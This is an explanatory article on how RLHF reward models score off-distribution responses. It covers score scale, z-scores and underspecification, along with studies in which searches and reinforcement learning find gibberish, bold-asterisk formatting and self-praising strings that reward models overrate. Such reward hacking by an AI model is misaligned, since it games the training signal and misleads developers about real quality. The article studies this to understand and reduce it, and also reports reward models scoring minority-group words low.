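# Extreme and nonsensical reward-model scores on off-distribution responses, and their effect on policy optimisation

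## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works only as long as the scores track quality, and on unfamiliar text they can be completely unrelated to it. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless strings of word fragments that averaged +43.78 on a top-ranked reward model, while proper answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged +17.48.

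The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Reward models are still used where no program can check the answer, which is why *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses one for open-ended quality.

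### From preferences to scores

RLHF starts with a language model that already follows instructions. The next step is to collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two or more responses and marks which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example where the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

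Comparing two answers is easier than grading one, because annotators don't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means, but the results are still noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and any two annotators agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model that learns from these comparisons is usually a language model with a new final layer. The original layer outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers replace it with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, 4,096 in a typical model with 7 billion parameters, and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. The score can be any real number.

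To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response to the rejected one is then

P = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability:

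loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of the rejected responses they are paired with.

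### From scores to a trained policy

In the last step of RLHF the language model becomes the policy, the model that training pushes towards high scores. A frozen copy from before this step, the reference model, stays behind as a fixed point from which to measure the policy's drift. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The second is the KL penalty, which is scaled by the coefficient β. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. With β at 0.1, a response that is a thousand times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses 0.69 points.

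The OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the reward model's training data. The second reason rests on the assumption that scores are reliable only near that data.

Training updates the policy in small steps, and the direction and size of each step depend on the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy generates several responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

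A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this and other uses, such as filtering training data for language models.

Checking whether higher scores still mean better answers requires a measure of true quality, called the gold reward. Human judges can provide it, but they are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the answers of policies trained against those smaller models.

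### When is a score extreme?

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of σ(2), or about 88%, that the higher-scored response is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Adding 100 to every score therefore doesn't change how well a reward model fits the data.

The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt. If we add 100 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 40 from the score of every response to another, no comparison changes, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where f depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective, because adding the same amount to every response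 to a prompt doesn't favour any of them.

A reward model's score has no natural zero. Developers choose one after training the model, and the meaning of a score of +2 depends on their choice. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The earlier summarisation work set the zero at the average score of human-written reference summaries, and Gao and colleagues set it at the average score of the policy's responses before training.

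The unit of the score means a little more than its zero, at least in principle. If the Bradley–Terry probabilities are accurate, a lead of one point multiplies the odds of preference by e, about 2.7. But the probabilities are often inaccurate, and the spread of the scores depends on the training data and on how long training continues to widen the gaps. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their smaller reward models because the training labels recorded only which response was preferred, not by how much. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which combined reward-model scores with marks from an automatic answer checker, divided the scores by 20 to bring the two closer in scale. Unlike the zero, the unit also affects the best policy, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

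A raw score is therefore a poor guide to a response's quality. The reward model that gave GPT-5's answers an average of +17.48 over 100 prompts gave +28.75 to its answer about the worst thing in graduate-student life. That answer may have been better than most, or the prompt may have a higher baseline, since the loss doesn't tie the baselines of different prompts together. Another reward model from the same series, built on a different language model, gave the same GPT-5 answers an average of only +8.12. A positive score also doesn't mean that people liked the response. *Rufus-Air* reports that in a public dataset of human comparisons, both the preferred and the rejected responses received high positive scores.

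What counts is the distance from ordinary responses to the same prompt, measured in standard deviations:

z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − m(x)) / s(x).

Here m(x) and s(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of ordinary responses to prompt x, such as responses sampled from the reference model. A score is extreme if z is far from zero in either direction. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change z, because r and m shift by the same amount. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change it either, because the numerator and denominator grow or shrink by the same factor.

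Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a mean score of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores 2 is then extreme, because it is five standard deviations below the mean, even though its score is small and positive. On another reward model, where ordinary responses average −60 with a standard deviation of 15, a score of −75 is unremarkable, because it is only one standard deviation below the mean.

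There is no agreed cut-off for calling a score extreme. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses 1.96 standard deviations, but for how much reward models disagree about a response, compared with their usual disagreement about an ordinary policy's output. The same threshold would be loose for scores, because about one in forty draws from a normal distribution is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, and a training run samples thousands of responses.

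An extreme score is also not necessarily wrong, since a very bad answer may deserve a score five standard deviations below the mean. A score can be nonsensical without being extreme, as when a page of junk scores in the middle of the ordinary range.

### Which responses are off-distribution?

A prompt or response is off-distribution if it is unlike those the reward model was trained on. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, separate two cases. In prompt shift, the prompts change, as when a reward model trained on one domain scores responses in another. In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source.

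RLHF produces response shift by itself, since every update changes what the policy writes while the reward model stays the same. In *Rufus-Air*, the shift exists from the first step because the off-the-shelf reward model was trained before the policy existed, so its training data could not have included the policy's answers.

Some distance from the training data is unavoidable. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) measure it with two ratios, the share of all possible prompts that annotators have covered and the share of all possible outputs to those prompts. Both are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, while the InstructGPT comparisons covered 33,000 prompts with at most nine responses each. This count shows how much of the space the training data leave uncovered, but it overstates the practical problem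 because most of those strings are junk that no policy would ordinarily write.

Unfamiliar responses seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then again with the prompts, the summaries or both translated into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred, so guessing would give 50%.

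| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

In a further test, they scrambled the text by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they had expected. This suggests that the model judged summaries with little regard to what they were supposed to summarise. The test covered one reward model on one task, and the sizes of the drops may not carry over to current models.

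Different kinds of strange responses test different things about a reward model. The crudest kind is random text, which anyone can see deserves a low score. It can be tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, or sentences with so many words swapped that they no longer mean anything.

A fluent but irrelevant answer is a well-written response to a different question, such as a good bread recipe in reply to a request for tax advice. The prompt and the response may each resemble the reward model's training data, so that only their combination is off-distribution. A reward model has to use the prompt to score such an answer sensibly.

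Odd but readable answers are harder to judge, because a low score for one may be wrong. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. One model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, and gave 4.22 to "sonder", a coined word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as full as one's own. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 58% preference for "LOVE", which seems fair. A rule that lowered the score of every unusual answer would penalise "sonder" as well as nonsense.

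A policy can produce any of these responses by chance during sampling. They can also result from optimisation, when a search for high scores tries many candidates and keeps those the reward model overrates. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 came from such a search.

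## What scores do nonsense and irrelevant responses get?

Nonsense usually gets a low score, unless someone has searched for nonsense that scores high. One reward model gave random strings of tokens an average of −3.42, about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, but gave gibberish found by such a search an average of +43.78. Fluent answers to the wrong question are harder for reward models to detect, and some models have scored most of them above correct answers.

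### One-word answers

Christian and colleagues tested an unusually wide range of strange responses. They used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. Nine of the models were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, at the time, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens in reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma. They include word fragments, scraps of code, emoji, blank space and control tokens, so most of the answers were nonsense. The table gives the average and spread of the scores for the tokens that the vocabularies share.

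| Reward model | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.61 | 3.09 | 1.13 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | under 0.04 | 1.06 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.28 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.27 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.24 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
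| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.70 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.42 | 3.46 | 0.88 |

Average scores of −30 and +17 don't show which reward model penalises junk more, because each model's scale has its own zero. For example, the two Skywork models built on Gemma are versions of the same reward model, with the same underlying language model and size. Both rank "LOVE" first, but their averages are 21 points apart.

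Scores for ordinary answers show the same variety. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They plotted the scores that different reward models gave these responses. Few of the distributions were bell-shaped, fewer were centred near zero, and none were both. They also tested language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which can stand in for a reward model. All of these gave large negative scores, because a DPO score is a sum of log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. A large negative DPO score therefore doesn't mean that the response is bad.

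The skewness column is more informative than the means because skewness doesn't depend on a reward model's zero point or unit. Skewness is positive when the long tail of a distribution lies above the average. It is positive for all ten reward models, though only barely for one. Most tokens get similar, low scores, and a small number of good answers get higher scores spread over a wider range.

On GRM-Gemma2-2B, the top answer, "LOVE", is about seven standard deviations above the average token, while the lowest-scoring token is only about three below it. On GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "freedom" is about six above and the lowest token is again about three below. With more than 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, the most extreme values would lie between four and five standard deviations from the mean on either side. So the low tail is shorter than normal and the high tail is longer. (These distances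 use the spread of the whole vocabulary, which is mostly junk. They are not the z of the previous section, which uses the spread of ordinary answers.)

Bad single-word answers therefore get similar scores. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may suit RLHF, since training pushes the policy towards the top of the scale and needs fine distinctions there. But reward models seem to tell bad answers apart poorly. To check this, they used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The data cover about 7,500 topics and 1.8 million choices.

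Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29 between people and reward models over all topics. It was 0.19 among the 100 topics that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Visitors to the website ranked the Holocaust last, while most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not.

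### Real mistakes in the rankings

The zero point and unit of a reward model's scores can't change how it ranks two answers to the same prompt. Ranking errors are therefore real misjudgements, and Christian and colleagues found them at both the top and bottom of the rankings.

The lowest-ranked responses on GRM-Llama3.2-3B are mostly code fragments. The lowest is ".assertFalse", at −11.43, and a low score is reasonable for programming syntax given as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The second lowest is "homosexuals", at −11.31, below "jihadists" and almost every code fragment in the vocabulary. The average token scores −6.78 on this model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply that people would prefer a token with the average score to "homosexuals" 99% of the time.

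GRM-Gemma2-2B is from the same developer but is built on a different language model. Its lowest-ranked tokens are mostly slurs and words for violence, and they include "blacks" and "pathologist", both at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. The same bias appeared in the comparison with EloEverything, where visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th and the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

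Christian and colleagues think that words for minority groups score low because they appear more often in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because developers document their training data poorly. It also wouldn't explain why "pathologist" gets the score it does.

The rare word "sonder" scored nearly as high as "LOVE" on GRM-Gemma2-2B. It is one of a few words that score high both as the best thing ever and as the worst. "Depends" and "impossible" do too, but they make sense as refusals to choose. "Sonder" doesn't, so its high score may reflect a general preference for such words in the training data more than its fit to the question.

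GRM-Llama3-8B made clearer mistakes. It also ranked "LOVE" first, but its second choice was a control token that marks the end of a text, which a user would see as a blank answer. Its top twenty also included the programming terms ".Nullable" and "InterruptedException". When the same reward model scored the EloEverything topics as candidates for the greatest thing, person or concept ever, it ranked "Sports bra" first.

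The end-of-text token is the closest thing in these results to an empty answer. It is weak evidence, because it is a single token and only one of the ten reward models ranked it in its top twenty. A control token may also affect a reward model in ways that a truly empty response would not, because control tokens have a special role in formatting conversations. Language models that act as judges have a known weakness to trivial additions. Zhang and colleagues note that they can give a wrong answer high marks because of a single added colon.

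Christian and colleagues also found that words used more often in English tended to score higher. This could be because pleasant words are more common, so the researchers controlled for whether a word is positive or negative. The effect of frequency remained statistically significant in five of the ten reward models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst thing ever.

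### How low does nonsense score?

Longer nonsense can score lower than any single token. Christian and colleagues ran an automated search on GRM-Gemma2-2B that swapped tokens in a response to lower its score. The lowest-scoring single token got −9.63. The search found a three-token response that scored −12.59 and longer strings of code fragments that scored as low as −16.97, although the last score is for a slightly different prompt that didn't ask for one word.

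These are worst cases, so they don't show how unselected nonsense scores. The best evidence on that is a baseline in Zhang and colleagues' study of gibberish. For each of 100 prompts, they generated eight strings of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, then scored them with two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The strings averaged −3.42 on the Llama-based model and −7.94 on the Qwen-based one.

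A raw score of −3.42 isn't extreme, and on some of the reward models in the table above, only an unusually good word would score that high. But the random strings score 21 points below GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model and 16 points below on the Qwen-based one, which are very large gaps under the Bradley–Terry formula. The strings' scores also vary little. On the Llama-based model, the highest of the eight strings for a prompt averaged −2.33 and the lowest averaged −4.16. None of the 800 strings beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt on that model, and only 1% did on the Qwen-based one.

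Before any training, Zhang and colleagues also scored ordinary language-model responses after replacing every token with a different one according to a fixed scheme. These scrambled responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, nearly 36 points below GPT-5's answers and 15 points below random tokens. Their scores were also less consistent, and nine of the 800 responses still outscored GPT-5's answers.

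It isn't clear why scrambled text scores so much lower than random text, but repetition may be one reason. A fixed scrambling scheme replaces a common token, such as a comma or "the", with the same odd token every time, so a few odd tokens recur throughout the text. In a random string, hardly any token occurs twice. Christian and colleagues' rankings weakly support this idea, because tokens made up of a long row of hash signs scored −10.81 on GRM-Llama3.2-3B, close to the bottom. But the high-scoring gibberish in the same study by Zhang and colleagues is also full of repeated fragments, so repetition alone can't determine the score.

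There is little evidence on large negative scores. The lowest scores come from artificial text and are reported as averages or single worst cases. The spread of scores for ordinary answers to the same prompts isn't reported, so we can't tell how many standard deviations below normal a score of −18 is. The figures also don't show how low a policy's own failures would score, such as an answer that breaks off halfway or gets stuck repeating a phrase. Those failures matter more in practice because a policy produces them on its own during training.

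### Fluent answers to the wrong question

An easy way to produce an irrelevant response is to pair a good response with a different prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) test reward models this way in *Poolwise*. They rescore each response under wrong prompts and measure how far its score falls, in standard deviations of the original scores.

The standard deviation here is calculated across answers to all prompts. Scores for answers to a single prompt usually vary less, so the drop would be larger relative to their standard deviation. Prompts also have different baseline scores, so moving an answer to a new prompt can raise or lower its score regardless of relevance. Over many mismatched pairs, these differences should largely cancel out.

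A drop of two standard deviations, for example, would show that a reward model used the prompt, but it would be a small penalty for a useless answer. An excellent answer that started two standard deviations above the average would still score about the same as a mediocre answer that addresses the question.

Near misses should be harder to catch because they look good on the surface. RewardBench includes pairs from LLMBar, an earlier set of trick questions for automatic judges. In 134 of these pairs, called "Neighbor", the worse response answers a closely related instruction. In another 92, called "GPTInst", it answers a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer higher, along with their accuracy on ordinary chat.

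| Reward model | Ordinary chat | Neighbor | GPTInst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 98.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 99.4% | 52.2% | 57.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 31.3% | 39.1% |

All five reward models were nearly perfect on ordinary chat, where one response is clearly better written or more complete than the other. On the near misses, only ArmoRM did much better than guessing, which would give 50%. Starling-RM-34B did much worse than guessing, and its errors can't be random, because it gave the higher score to the answer to the wrong question in 92 of the 134 Neighbor pairs. Something about the worse responses, perhaps length, detail or polish, must have raised their scores by more than their irrelevance lowered them. An older and smaller reward model from OpenAssistant was right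 in only 5.2% of the Neighbor pairs.

These results date from 2024, when ArmoRM was the best model on the benchmark. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts behaviour on irrelevant ones. In most comparisons both responses address the question, so a reward model can get nearly all of them right by judging writing quality. Lambert and colleagues found that most reward models had difficulty when two answers shared a style and differed only slightly in subject.

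LeVine and colleagues found similar evidence when they scrambled prompts. But reward models don't ignore prompts altogether. When Christian and colleagues changed "best thing ever" to "worst thing ever" in the prompt, scores rose for negative words and fell for positive ones. Code fragments and other junk scored low on both prompts.

### Nonsense found by a search

Very high scores appear when a search selects responses for their score. Christian and colleagues also ran their token-swapping search for high scores on GRM-Gemma2-2B. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one result was "LOVE" with two asterisks on each side, which many chat programs display as bold text. The plain word scores 4.56 on this model and the version with asterisks scores 9.05. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap implies that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks, which is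 surely too high, although some readers may like the emphasis.

The search found stranger text when responses could be longer. For a prompt that asked for the worst thing ever, without a one-word limit, it found an ungrammatical string that scored +7.52 and ends "This famous response WINS!" For the one-word version, the best short answers it found were "regret" and "despair" with asterisks, which scored +4.56 and +3.40. The longer string scored higher than these two sensible answers even though it contains praise for the response and names nothing bad. The prompts differed slightly, so the comparison is inexact. Many of the strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common.

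Zhang and colleagues used text much further from normal language. They trained a policy with reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's score as the reward. Before scoring, they replaced the policy's tokens with other tokens according to a fixed substitution, so the reward model received gibberish even when the policy had written normal sentences. They tried two kinds of substitution on each of the two Skywork reward models.

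| Response | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained gibberish, first substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, second substitution | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, the highest-scoring gibberish scores 26 points above GPT-5's answers, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5's answers and random tokens, which score lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point lead corresponds to odds of more than 100 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. On the Qwen-based model, the gibberish leads by only about 7 to 9 points.

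With the second substitution on the Llama-based model, all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, so the high averages don't come from a few outliers. Across prompts, the lowest-scoring of the eight responses averaged +42.78 and the highest-scoring averaged +44.54. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consisted of repeated programming terms, foreign word fragments and punctuation. It scored +43.75, and GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

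Strangeness alone can't explain these scores, because random tokens are just as strange and score far below real answers. The training run is further evidence, because the second substitution was already in place when the scrambled responses averaged −18.15, and it stayed the same while the average rose by 62 points. Only the policy changed, as it learned which of its responses would turn into text that the reward model overrates.

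The gibberish also scores much higher at full length than when it is cut short. Zhang and colleagues truncated responses from the first substitution at intervals of 256 tokens and scored them on the Llama-based model. The shortest versions had negative scores on average, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The average was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, but it was above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

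The last eighth of the text therefore added more than 23 points. Something about the complete string must matter, because the score would have risen steadily if each repeated fragment earned a small bonus. A possible reason is that the policy received scores only for complete responses, which could be up to 2,048 tokens long, so training never rewarded it for making an unfinished response score highly. The length test covered only one substitution and one reward model, so other high-scoring gibberish may behave differently.

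The experiment shows that such text exists and that a standard training algorithm can find it using only the reward model's scores. It doesn't show that an ordinary RLHF run would end up producing it. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, which would normally limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point. The substitution also let the policy write text that was likely under its own probabilities while the reward model received strings that a language model would hardly ever produce. An ordinary policy would have to write the gibberish itself, and since training only reinforces responses that the policy samples, it couldn't reinforce such strings until they began to appear. Both reward models also come from the same series, and others may be easier or harder to exploit.

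A policy is much more likely to produce asterisks. Christian and colleagues asked five of Google's Gemma chat models for the greatest thing ever, and in four of them the double asterisk that opens bold text was among the three most likely first tokens. A policy that starts from one of these models would write some bold answers from the start of training, and a reward model like GRM-Gemma2-2B could give them several extra points for the formatting.

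## Why are scores unreliable on unfamiliar responses?

At best, training determines the differences between the scores of responses that annotators have compared. All other scores depend on how the network generalises, and many different reward models fit the same comparisons. The loss keeps falling as the differences grow, so it sets no limit on the scores. Nearly all the comparisons are between sensible answers, so the data contain little information about how to score nonsense.

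### Many functions fit the same comparisons

Suppose a reward model uses a single feature, f, the average number of exclamation marks at the end of a sentence. In the training data, f runs from 0 to 1, and people prefer cheerful answers with f = 1 to flat ones with f = 0 in 88% of comparisons. The linear reward model r = 2f fits this well, since σ(2) is about 88%. If the policy ends every sentence with 15 exclamation marks, the response scores 30, which is 28 points more than the most cheerful answer in the training data. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts odds of more than a trillion to one that a person would prefer this response to that answer.

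Nothing in the data supports that score. The curve r = 2.2f − 0.2f² fits just as well. Like the straight line, it gives 0 at f = 0 and 2 at f = 1, and it stays within 0.05 points of the line in between. The two functions' predicted preferences differ by about one percentage point at most, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. At f = 15, though, the curve gives −12, so two reward models that are practically identical on the training data give the same strange response scores that are 42 points apart.

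Training data can leave some of a reward model's weights undetermined, a problem called underspecification. Liu and colleagues point out that when the final layer computes a weighted sum, reward modelling becomes logistic regression on the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. If a feature never differs within a pair, the data can't determine its weight. The problem gets worse with more features, and a real reward model has thousands. Suppose one feature is 1 for coherent text and 0 for gibberish, and every response in the training data is coherent. Its weight could be +10, 0 or −10 without changing any prediction on the training pairs. Depending on the weight, the feature would lower gibberish's score relative to ordinary answers by 10 points, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 10 points.

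*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found such disagreement between real reward models. Models that performed similarly on familiar data gave very different scores once policy training had changed the responses, and a policy trained against one reward model didn't necessarily score better on another trained on the same data. But the reward models also shared some errors, and policies exploited those too. Underspecification can't be the whole explanation, because arbitrary choices between equally good fits would not produce the same errors each time.

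### Wider gaps always lower the loss

Widening the score gap between two responses lowers the loss even when the reward model already ranks them correctly. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1 point, 0.05 at 3 points and 0.00005 at 10 points, and it never reaches zero. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above one lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of scores minimises the loss.

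Disagreement between annotators can stop the gap between two responses' scores from widening indefinitely. If three in four people prefer one response to the other, the gap that minimises the training loss is log 3, or about 1.1 points. A wider gap would raise the loss on the dissenting votes by more than it lowered the loss on the others. But this works only if the data contain the dissenting votes, or if the network treats similar pairs alike. A large network that can memorise single votes can keep widening the gaps, even on pairs where the annotator made a mistake.

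In practice the score gaps stay finite because their growth slows and training eventually stops. The gradient that widens a gap is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.27 at 1 point and 0.05 at 3 points. The final size of the gaps therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training, as well as on how strongly people prefer one answer.

Wider gaps between scores make errors on unfamiliar responses larger. Suppose the reward model scores the worse of two unfamiliar responses 1 point higher, which gives it a 73% probability of being the better one. If further training triples all the scores, that probability rises to 95%. Similarly, raising the weight on exclamation marks from 2 to 6 widens the gap between flat and cheerful answers by 4 points, but it raises the score of the answer with 15 exclamation marks from 30 to 90.

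### How training inflates the hidden states

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced the growth of scores to one part of the network. The score is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the weights W of the last layer (the head) and the hidden state h that the rest of the network passes to it. It can therefore be written as

r(x, y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ,

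where ‖·‖ is the norm, or length, of a list of numbers treated as an arrow, and ψ is the angle between the two arrows. The gap between a chosen and a rejected response has the same form:

gap = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)‖ · cos ψ′,

where ψ′ is the angle between W and the difference of the two hidden states. To widen the gap, training has to increase at least one of the three factors.

The norm of the head hardly changes. It starts near 1 because of how developers usually set the initial random weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to W, which determines how far each training step moves the head, has the size

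σ(−gap) · ‖h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)‖.

The second factor is small at the start of training because the hidden states of a pretrained language model lie close together, and the first factor is small later because the gaps have widened. Hong and colleagues trained reward models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with four random seeds each and found that the norm of the head stayed near 1.

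The cosine can't exceed 1, so wide score gaps require hidden states that are far apart. In two 3-billion-parameter reward models, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily during training. The distance also varied more from pair to pair as training went on, with a long tail of pairs whose hidden states were very far apart.

Hong and colleagues conclude that excessive variation in hidden-state norms is the main reason reward models generalise poorly. Their derivation alone doesn't establish this, because two hidden states can move apart by changing direction while their norms stay the same. Their comparison of training losses gives mixed support. A loss that pushes the scores of chosen and rejected responses even further apart gave worse results than the plain Bradley–Terry loss, as their theory predicts. But a loss that divides each gap by the size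 of the two scores, which should remove the incentive to inflate them, gave the worst results. They infer that the norm carries useful information and needs only mild restraint.

### Can a penalty on the average restrain extreme scores?

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (mean score of the batch)².

The batch is the set of pairs in one training step, usually 128 pairs in the experiments, and the mean covers both chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.001 in most tests.

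Hong and colleagues argue that penalising the squared mean of a batch's scores discourages outliers in both directions because the gradient for each response is proportional to its own score, but the gradient is actually proportional to the batch mean, so it is the same for every response. If one response scores +50, another −50 and the rest 0, the mean is zero, so the penalty and its gradient are zero too. The gradient they give is that of the mean of the squared scores, which would pull each extreme score towards zero.

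The squared mean does have a weak indirect effect on spread. Batches are random samples, so their means vary, and they vary more when the scores do. Over many batches of n randomly drawn pairs, the average penalty is

λ · (M² + V / n),

where M is the mean score over the whole dataset and V is the variance of the pairs' midpoints. (A pair's midpoint is the average of its two scores.) The V term discourages the reward model from giving some prompts much higher baselines than others. With 128 pairs in a batch, it has less than a hundredth of the weight of the M² term. And since the midpoint of +50 and −50 is zero, it doesn't limit the gap within a pair at all.

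Even so, the hidden-state norms varied much less in reward models trained with the penalty, and they stayed in a similar range on unfamiliar prompts and responses. The formula doesn't explain why. It may be because the head in their setup is a weighted sum with no constant term, so the network can't correct the mean by adding a constant in the last layer and has to change the hidden states or the weights.

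The effect on accuracy was smaller. The team trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They tested the reward models on new prompts with responses from four other language models. Agreement with ArmoRM, measured by Kendall's τ, rose by 0.001 to 0.024 in all four reward models for which they give full results.

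On RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences, a stronger penalty made larger reward models more accurate on hard pairs but less accurate on easy ones.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
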